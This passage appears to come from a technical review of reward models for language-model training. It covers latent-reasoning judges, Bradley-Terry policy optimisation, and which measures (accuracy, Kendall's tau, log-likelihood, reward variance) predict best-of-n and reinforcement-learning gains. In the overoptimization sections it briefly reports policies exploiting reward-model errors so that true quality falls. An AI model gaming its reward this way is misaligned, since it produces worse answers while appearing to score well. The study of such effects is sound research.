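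*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap between the two sides as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Here they are the distribution of traces the model writes and the distribution of traces given that the label is correct. In the example, the model writes each trace half of the time, but a correct label comes from the better trace 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511, which is the difference between −0.693 and −1.204.

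Averaging the probabilities of several traces before taking the logarithm can narrow the gap. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) proves that adding samples never loosens such a bound. The table shows the bound's value for the two-trace example.

| Traces averaged before taking the logarithm | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.204 |
| 2 | −0.949 |
| 4 | −0.801 |
| 8 | −0.739 |
| 32 | −0.703 |
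| No limit | −0.693 |

Another way is to train a helper model that is given the correct answer and writes traces likely to lead to it, as Zhou and colleagues do for mathematics and other reasoning tasks. The objective then penalises the helper for traces that the main model would be unlikely to write. In the example, a helper that writes the better trace 90% of the time has an average log-likelihood of −0.325 and a penalty of 0.368. Subtracting the penalty gives −0.693, so the gap disappears. The helper is useful only in training, because the correct answer is unknown when the judge is in use.

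### How LatentRM uses the bound

Lee and colleagues decided against a helper because it would require training another language model, and because a model that already knows the label might invent a justification for it rather than find good reasons. LatentRM maximises the simple one-trace bound instead.

In each training step, the writing model takes a prompt with all its answers and samples eight traces, each with criteria, evaluations and written scores. The scoring model's output layer computes each answer's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state at the last token before that answer's written score. The learned weights are the same for all answers. The written scores of earlier answers can affect the scores computed for later ones.

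The Plackett-Luce formula converts the computed scores into the probability of the preference label, p. Training then updates both models.

The scoring model learns by ordinary gradient steps that increase ln(p). With two answers, each step raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's, with a strength of 1 − p. The strength is therefore 0.1 when a trace gives the label a probability of 90%, and 0.9 when it gives the label 10%.

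Training the writing model requires reinforcement learning, because a gradient can't pass through the random choice of words. The reward for a trace is ln(p) minus the average ln(p) over the prompt's traces. If the only two traces gave the label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, ln(p) would be −0.105 and −2.303, and the rewards would be +1.099 and −1.099. Training would make the first trace more likely and the second less likely. A trace in the wrong format gets a reward 1 lower than the worst valid trace.

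Lee and colleagues also tested whether an output layer is better than written scores when the reasoning is the same. They trained a judge for Kendall's tau and gave a scalar reward model the same text that preceded each of the judge's written scores. The scalar model's rank correlation was markedly higher during training. Unlike the comparison with ScalarRM, this one holds the reasoning fixed, but it uses the training data.

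### One trace or many

LatentRM's reported log-likelihoods, including its micro average of −1.031, depend on one sampled trace per item. For a single item, a trace can give a value above the log marginal likelihood, as the better trace does in the example. Averaged over traces, the reported value can't exceed the log marginal likelihood, so running LatentRM several times per item and averaging the probabilities should improve its log-likelihood. Repeated runs wouldn't improve ScalarRM's log-likelihood, because it writes no trace.

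Averaging the scores would help too. Suppose one trace gives a pair a score gap of 2.197 (a probability of 90%) and another gives it a gap of 0 (50%).

| Method | Probability | Log-likelihood if the label agrees | Log-likelihood if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trace at random | 90% or 50% | −0.399 on average | −1.498 on average |
| Average the probabilities | 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 |
| Average the score gaps | 75% | −0.288 | −1.386 |

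Both kinds of averaging beat a single trace whichever answer people preferred. Only averaging the probabilities estimates the marginal likelihood.

The size of the gain depends on how much the traces disagree, which depends on the training reward. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, measured the gain for language models that reason about mathematics problems. They used the problem's reference answer in place of a preference label, and rewarded a trace with either the probability of that answer or its logarithm. The table shows results on MATH, a set of competition problems, with log-probabilities averaged over the answer's tokens.

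| Model | Reward | Log-probability, 1 trace | Log-probability, 32 traces | Accuracy, most likely tokens | Accuracy, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Log-probability | −0.79 | −0.68 | 43.3% | 34.7% |
| | Probability | −1.97 | −1.32 | 44.2% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Log-probability | −0.44 | −0.39 | 56.8% | 44.2% |
| | Probability | −1.77 | −1.03 | 56.5% | 53.3% |

Averaging over 32 traces improved the log-probability by 0.05 to 0.11 for the models trained with it as the reward, and by 0.65 to 0.74 for the others. A reward of ln(p) heavily penalises the occasional terrible trace, so models trained on it produce fewer of them and gain less from averaging.

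The same may be true of LatentRM and MultitaskRM, since MultitaskRM's reward is Kendall's tau. If MultitaskRM's traces disagree more, averaging would help it more, and LatentRM's micro-average lead of 0.022 could shrink or disappear. But preference labels are very different from mathematical answers, so we can't assume the gains would be the same size.

### What the logarithm changes

A reward equal to the log probability of the label increases much more when a bad trace improves than when a good one does. Raising the label's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 2.303 to this reward, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.095. A reward equal to the probability itself increases by 0.09 in both cases.

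The two rewards led to nearly the same accuracy on MATH when the models chose the most likely token at each step, but the models trained on the logarithm did worse when they sampled their answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that these models spread some probability over all plausible answers, which protects them from confident mistakes but makes sampled answers less reliable. A reward model doesn't sample its verdict from its probabilities, so this drawback matters less for a judge like LatentRM.

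The logarithm is most useful when the label's probability is tiny. On long mathematical proofs, rewarding the probability produced almost no learning, because every trace gave the exact reference proof a probability close to zero. A label that ranks eight answers without ties poses a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a random guess has a 1 in 40,320 chance of matching it. A trace that made the label ten times more likely than that would add only 0.0002 to a probability reward, but 2.303 to a log reward.

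A log reward can also train a model to stop reasoning. On the proofs, Llama-3.2-3B's average trace shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and the model ended up no better than one trained to write the proof directly. Before training, shorter traces tended to go with higher log-probabilities, which explains why they began to shrink. On short-answer problems, the traces also shrank at first but then recovered. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the traces long by penalising short ones or by holding the model closer to its original version, but both methods made the results worse.

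LatentRM counts a trace without the required parts as invalid. This gives some protection, but the required evaluations could still become short and uninformative if longer ones didn't help the scoring model.

The evidence on whether to average several traces inside the logarithm during training is mixed. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on MATH and found that the four-trace version did better than the one-trace bound. Using more traces, up to eight, also improved training accuracy for a given amount of change from the original model. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong difference between the four-trace and one-trace versions when the models chose the most likely tokens, and concluded that the extra complexity wasn't worthwhile. They think the one-trace version looked weak in Tang and colleagues' tests because those tests sampled answers at random.

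If a judge will run only once per item, the one-trace bound equals its expected log-likelihood, so the gap between the bound and the marginal likelihood is not an error.

### Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization

Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, train a judge on a likelihood without adding an output layer. Their method, BTPO, assesses each answer separately. The judge first writes an evaluation of the answer. The developer's program then asks whether the answer is good and reads the probability that the next token is "Yes". The judge doesn't write the verdict, so it can't format the verdict incorrectly.

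This probability serves as the answer's Bradley-Terry strength. Let p₁ be the preferred answer's probability of "Yes", averaged over all its possible traces, and p₂ the same average for the other answer. The probability of the preference label is:

P = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

Averages of 0.8 and 0.2 give the label a probability of 80%. This probability depends only on the ratio of the two averages, so two good answers with averages of 0.9 and 0.8 get the same preference probability, about 53%, as two bad ones with 0.09 and 0.08.

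The simple lower bound doesn't work for this formula. The formula's logarithm is ln(p₁) − ln(p₁ + p₂), and each term contains an average over traces. Replacing the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms lowers both ln(p₁) and ln(p₁ + p₂). Because the second is subtracted, the total can rise or fall. The table shows two examples in which one answer's traces disagree.

| "Yes" for the preferred answer | "Yes" for the other answer | Logarithm of P | Average logarithm over sampled pairs of traces |
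|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.1 | Always 0.5 | −0.693 | −1.117 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | −0.693 | −0.606 |

The average logarithm is too low in the first case and too high in the second. Training on this average would reward the judge for writing inconsistent evaluations of rejected answers.

The difficulty comes from averaging the strengths before taking their ratio, not from the traces alone. A developer could instead calculate the ratio for each pair of traces and average the results, much as LatentRM's marginal likelihood averages the label's probability. That would give 40.5% in the first case and 59.5% in the second, and Jensen's inequality would apply again. The advantage of averaging the strengths first, as Feng and colleagues do, is that each answer keeps the same strength in every comparison, so the preferences can't form a cycle.

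BTPO estimates the gradient of the log-likelihood directly. The loss is −ln(p₁) + ln(p₁ + p₂). Writing ∇ for the gradient, and using the fact that ∇p = p × ∇ln(p), the gradient of the loss is:

−∇ln(p₁) + (p₁∇ln(p₁) + p₂∇ln(p₂)) / (p₁ + p₂)

Collecting the terms gives:

−w × (∇ln(p₁) − ∇ln(p₂)), where w = p₂ / (p₁ + p₂)

The weight w is the probability the judge gives to the wrong order. If the averages are 0.2 for the preferred answer and 0.6 for the other, w is 0.75 and the pair has a strong influence on training. If the averages are swapped, w is 0.25. The paper's formula for estimating w has the preferred answer's probabilities in the numerator, which would give the most influence to pairs the judge already orders correctly. This appears to be a slip, because it contradicts the gradient and the explanation in the text.

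The remaining step is to estimate ∇ln(p) for each answer. BTPO samples four traces per answer and weights each by its share of the total "Yes" probability. Traces with "Yes" probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 get weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Training increases the probability of writing the preferred answer's traces, and of "Yes" after them, in proportion to the weights, and decreases both for the other answer.

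The estimate approaches the true gradient as the number of traces grows, but with only four it can be biased. The implementation also departs from the formula by using the weights as rewards in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. After this division, four nearly equal weights can have as much effect as four very different ones.

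### BTPO's results

Feng and colleagues trained four small language models on three preference datasets and measured accuracy on 784 to 1,000 held-out pairs per dataset. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of an ordinary scalar Bradley-Terry model, then that of BTPO.

| Starting model | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.1%, 68.5% | 57.0%, 58.7% | 76.3%, 85.4% |
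| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9%, 70.4% | 58.7%, 60.1% | 84.5%, 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.2%, 70.5% | 58.7%, 61.4% | 77.2%, 81.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4%, 72.2% | 63.4%, 65.2% | 80.4%, 84.2% |

BTPO is more accurate in all twelve comparisons, by up to 4.8, 2.7 and 9.1 percentage points on the three sets. The gains on instruction following range from 1.4 to 2.7 points, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the consistency across models is better evidence than any single gain. For Qwen2.5-7B, another table in the paper lists BTPO's accuracy on mathematics as 85.4% instead of 87.6%, which would reduce the gain there from 3.1 points to 0.9.

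The margins over judges trained with ordinary reinforcement learning are much larger. Judges rewarded for picking the better of two answers reached only 50% to 54% on instruction following and mathematics. Wrongly formatted verdicts may explain some of this low accuracy, since Feng and colleagues did not first train the judges on examples and raised any accuracy below 50% to 50%. To check, they tested RM-R1, a published judge that had received such training. It reached 52.2% on instruction following and 55.0% on mathematics, so format errors are probably not the whole explanation.

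Further tests with Llama-3.2-3B separate the effects of the reasoning and the weight w:

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, no reasoning | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| Scalar model with traces from the untrained judge | 69.1% | 59.6% | 78.1% |
| BTPO without the weight | 59.1% | 58.5% | 62.1% |
| BTPO | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |

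Traces from the untrained judge barely help the scalar model, so the gains seem to require training the reasoning, although BTPO also produces its scores differently. The weight gives a pair that the judge orders correctly with 5% probability 19 times as much influence as one it orders correctly with 95% probability. Without the weight, both pairs count equally, and accuracy falls by 11.4 points on the first set and 19.5 on mathematics, to well below the scalar model.

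Although BTPO trains on a likelihood, Feng and colleagues report only accuracy. Their results therefore don't show whether its probabilities are better than the scalar model's, or whether they are overconfident. They also test with a single trace of the most likely tokens per answer, whereas the training objective averages over many traces. Calculating a held-out log-likelihood would need no extra link function. Researchers would sample enough traces for each answer to get stable averages of the "Yes" probabilities, then put those averages into the formula for P. With only a few traces, the estimate could be too high or too low.

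## Which measure predicts success in use

A better score on held-out preferences is useful only if it leads to better answers when developers use the reward model for best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

### Best-of-n

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses a simple case in which a reward model's score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed with variances V and N, the expected quality of an answer that scores s above average is s × V / (V + N) above average.

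The highest of n scores is on average c × √(V + N) above the mean, where c depends only on n. Choosing the answer with that score therefore raises quality by c × V / √(V + N) on average, whereas choosing by true quality would raise it by c × √V. The ratio of the two gains is √(V / (V + N)), which is the correlation between score and quality. For normal distributions this correlation equals sin(π × tau / 2), so Kendall's tau alone determines what fraction of the possible gain best-of-n achieves.

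| Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 31% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 59% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 81% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 95% |

In this simple case, a larger n never lowers the quality of the chosen answer. Gao and colleagues found that stronger selection eventually does lower it, so the errors of real reward models aren't just independent noise.

*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) uses a formula that allows for cases where scores and quality are negatively correlated. If a share β of cases are like this, the effective correlation is (1 − β) times the average positive correlation, minus β times the average size of the negative ones. For example, if β is 20% and the positive and negative correlations average 0.5 and −0.3, the effective correlation is 0.34. The study fitted the formula's scale to the results of perfect selection, then used correlations from validation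 data to predict best-of-n results for up to 30 answers. The average error was 2.9% across 15 combinations of task and reward model.

Pairwise accuracy and similar measures also predict best-of-n results well in a much larger comparison. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models on seven tests, and the models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. On most of that benchmark, a reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, which is itself a small best-of-n test. The 113 models varied widely in quality, so the correlation is less useful for choosing between two similar models. A correlation pooled across prompts can also greatly overstate how well a judge will choose, as Landesberg's study of best-of-4 showed.

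Log-likelihood has no obvious advantage as a predictor of success in use. Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models after the experiments to minimise the loss, and they note that the rescaling doesn't affect best-of-n.

### Accuracy and human votes

In 2024, Frick and colleagues tested which measures predict how much people like a language model after training. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's top-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and an answer from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one. Frick and colleagues then trained each copy on its reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without using the scores. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models in 12,190 votes,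 which gave each model an Arena Score.

Pairwise accuracy on human preferences predicted the Arena Scores best, while Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau had almost no relationship with them. But Frick and colleagues calculated both correlations on rankings of 20 language models, whereas Lee and colleagues calculate Kendall's tau on answers to the same prompt, so the result isn't evidence against that use of tau. For prompts with two answers and no ties, Lee and colleagues' tau is accuracy on a different scale.

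LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* lists the results for each reward model on hard prompts. The table compares four of them with the Arena Scores.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman correlation over 20 models | Arena Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
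| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |

The original Llama model scored 1178, so training with either Skywork model brought no improvement. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the worst accuracy of the nine but the best Spearman correlation, because its errors on individual answers mostly cancelled out when it ranked whole models. LMArena suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and Spearman correlation to choose a judge for comparing language models.

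Across all nine reward models, the correlation with the Arena Scores is 0.71 for the accuracies in this list and −0.05 for the Spearman correlations. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

The experiment also can't show whether log-likelihood would have been a better predictor. Training used only the order in which the reward models' scores ranked the answers, so doubling every score would have produced the same training pairs. Reinforcement learning that uses the scores directly is a better test of whether their sizes matter.

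### Why the spread of rewards matters

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still train a language model very slowly. This happens because reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average.

Suppose a language model writes answers A and B equally often. In the simplest version of the method, the push towards A is A's probability times the difference between A's score and the average score. If A scores 1 and B scores −1, the push is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If they score 0.01 and −0.01, the push is 0.005, a hundred times weaker, even though the reward model's accuracy is 100% in both cases.

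If the gaps between a reward model's scores are all too small, a developer can multiply every score by the same number. That doesn't help when the only large gaps involve answers the language model rarely writes. For example, the reward model might score two common answers, A and B, almost the same and a nonsensical answer, C, much lower. Its scores then have a wide range, but the answers that come up in training differ very little in score.

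Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over a language model's possible answers to the same prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so making the variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer.

They also prove, for a simplified language model with a separate parameter for each answer, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with one that orders almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model only has to give one good answer a much higher score than all the others.

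To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, provided the true reward. They trained five of the reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and UltraFeedback's, and built the sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order. They put all the models' rewards on the same scale.

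| Share of training prompts with Pythia's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

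The −0.28 depends on the artificial sixth model. Reward variance and accuracy on Pythia's answers rank the other five models identically, so comparing those five can't reveal which of the two matters. The experiment shows that accuracy can fail as a predictor, but not that it usually does.

Variance predicts the speed of learning better than it predicts the final result. For about the first two passes, training with one of the learned reward models worked better than training with ArmoRM itself, whose variance was only 0.256. With longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under a learned reward model, and it can fall as the language model exploits errors in the scores. In best-of-n, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

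Pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau don't measure the spread of rewards, but log-likelihood partly reflects it. A correctly ordered pair with a reward gap of 0.02 has a log-likelihood of −0.683, compared with −0.127 for a gap of 2. But when people are evenly split between two answers, a gap of zero gives the best log-likelihood and leaves reinforcement learning no signal for choosing between them. Held-out tests also usually contain answers from models other than the one developers plan to train. Developers can measure reward variance directly, without preference labels, by sampling answers from that model and scoring them with the reward model.

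### Held-out loss and true reward

The most direct evidence on log-likelihood comes from Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs and measured their loss on the rest. They then used the smaller models for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

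As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising while the true reward rose and then fell. For best-of-n, this formula fits the true reward well:

true reward = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the original ones. For best-of-n, that divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = α / (2β), and selecting more strongly than that makes the answers worse.

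Gao and colleagues expected two reward models with the same held-out loss to withstand optimisation equally well, even if one was larger and the other was trained on more data. They found "some weak evidence" for this in their best-of-1,000 results. With fewer than about 2,000 training pairs, the loss was hardly better than guessing, and the true reward after optimisation was correspondingly poor.

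Gao and colleagues did not compare how well loss and accuracy predict success in use. All their reward models learned from the same kind of data with the same objective, so the two measures probably improved together. The labels also contained no disagreement, because the answer that the large model scored higher was always labeled as better.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add what the earlier work lacked, a formula for the amount of preference data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence, the possible gain in true reward grows roughly as:

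√(the smaller of ln(M) and K)

More optimisation therefore helps only up to a limit set by the data, and that limit rises slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √ln(M) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward. For the smallest reward model, √ln(M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But ln(M) explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula √ln(M). The experiments used best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, with no human labels and without training a language model.

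This work revises the role of data size but not the link between loss and true reward. Its formula predicts the gain from the number of comparisons, so a developer can't use it to choose between two finished reward models trained on equal amounts of data.

### Calibrated probabilities as rewards

If the size of a reward matters, a calibrated probability might train a language model better than an arbitrary score. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested such a reward on mathematics problems in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They used a judge built by their company, FuturixAI. The judge is a language model that writes no reasoning and has an added output layer that gives the probability that an answer is correct. They averaged its probabilities over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then corrected them with a two-parameter curve fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other language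 models.

Each run trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps, and only the reward differed. One control was a judge built on the same underlying model, with the same prompt and the same kind of calibration, that used ordinary token probabilities. Another used the answer key, and a third gave random rewards, because earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve even with those.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after training | Calibration error during training |
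|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Calibrated token probabilities | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

The judge's reward worked about as well as the answer key, and the random control rules out the possibility that any training would have helped. The benefit of better calibration is much less certain. FuturixAI's judge had about half the calibration error of the token-probability judge, but its lead in final accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 3.1), based on one training run for each judge.

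Even a clear lead could have come from either better calibration or better ranking, because FuturixAI's judge also had a higher AUROC, 0.956 against 0.943 for the token-probability judge. Training with uncalibrated probabilities from the same judge would have isolated the effect of calibration, but Agnihotri and Kapoor did not do this. They point out that in 57% of cases, the eight sampled answers to a problem were all correct or all wrong, so neither judge could provide much useful signal.

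The calibration also did not carry over to harder problems. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the language model usually got wrong, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The reward in this run also gave partial credit for correct steps. Final accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when the answer key was used for the reward, though the difference could be due to chance.

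### The same measure on different test data

Some failed predictions come from the test data rather than the measure. Frick and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena Scores of the trained models, although RewardBench also measures accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports that a higher RewardBench score doesn't necessarily lead to better results after training. Answers grew longer and longer with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, while one with 72 billion kept their length stable and gave the best results.

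Across the five learned reward models in Razin and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers mostly rose as accuracy on Pythia's own answers fell. A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would have picked the model that was worst at judging the answers it would score in training.

The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model based on Llama 3.1. With reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, training raised the average result on nine tests from 54.1 to about 60, so a higher score in that range brought little benefit. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different branch of the Llama family, such as Llama Instruct, even if it had one of the highest scores. Training the reward model on different prompts from those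 used in reinforcement learning also lowered the results.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model. Reward variance may be one reason, since the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. In a further experiment by Razin and colleagues, the best of four public reward models depended on which language model was being trained.

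Rankings can also change sharply when researchers choose test pairs on which reward models disagree. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models on such pairs, with Claude Sonnet 4 deciding which answer was better. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads Malik and colleagues' published table, came last, agreeing with Claude on only 24.9% of its pairs. Because each pair sets two disagreeing models against each other, the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%, and a rate of 24.9% doesn't mean the model is wrong three quarters of the time in normal use.

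First place in this test also does not guarantee success in training. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B won with 91.6% agreement, but it had the lowest accuracy of the nine models that Frick and colleagues used for training. Luo and colleagues used an AI judge and Frick and colleagues used human votes, which may explain part of the difference.

Which model scores better on a probability-based measure can also depend on the test data. Agnihotri and Kapoor gave their judge and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B 100 calibration labels each. The judge had the better Brier score on individual answers from Frick and colleagues' benchmark (0.184 against 0.217), but the Skywork model had the better score on RewardBench 2 (0.153 against 0.214).

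### Lee and colleagues' policy training

Lee and colleagues tested their reward models on outside benchmarks and in reinforcement learning. They used each reward model to train a copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps, then had another language model, Qwen3.7-plus, compare the copies' answers on 200 prompts from each of the five test sets. They corrected the results for that model's preference for longer answers. The last column shows how often the copy trained with LatentRM beat each of the other copies.

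| Method | Kendall's tau, five test sets | Accuracy, RM-Bench | Accuracy, PPE Correctness | LatentRM's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScalarRM | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% | 58.5% |
| GenerativeRM | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% | 51.5% |
| MultitaskRM | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% | 52.0% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% | – |

The generative judge scores well below the scalar model on the study's own test sets, but 5.6 percentage points above it on RM-Bench. The judge also seems to have been the better choice for training, because the copy trained with LatentRM had a smaller advantage over the copy trained with the judge than over the one trained with the scalar model.

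Both tests measure only the order of the answers, so the reversal must come mainly from the data. The judge's lead on RM-Bench is largest on the hard pairs, where style is most misleading (75.9% against 61.6%), and disappears on the easy ones (86.2% against 86.7%). A scalar model that relies on style can do well on familiar answers and still be a poor training signal for a language model that learns to exploit this weakness. Lee and colleagues report that LatentRM's copy won 58.5% of comparisons against the scalar model's copy, more than the 56.9% it won against the untrained model.

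Other data do not show the same reversal. On PPE Correctness, the judge scores slightly lower than the scalar model overall, because its worse results in coding and following instructions outweigh its lead in mathematics (85.6% against 76.1%).

With about 1,000 comparisons per win rate, the 95% margin of error is roughly 3 percentage points. LatentRM's lead over the scalar model's copy is therefore clear, but its leads over the judge's and MultitaskRM's copies could be due to chance. The margin doesn't account for variation between training runs.

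These results can't show whether log-likelihood or tau better predicts success in use, because the judge has no log-likelihood and both measures rank the other three methods in the same order. On OffsetBias, LatentRM scores better than MultitaskRM on both measures, but the copy trained with MultitaskRM gave better answers to prompts from that set.
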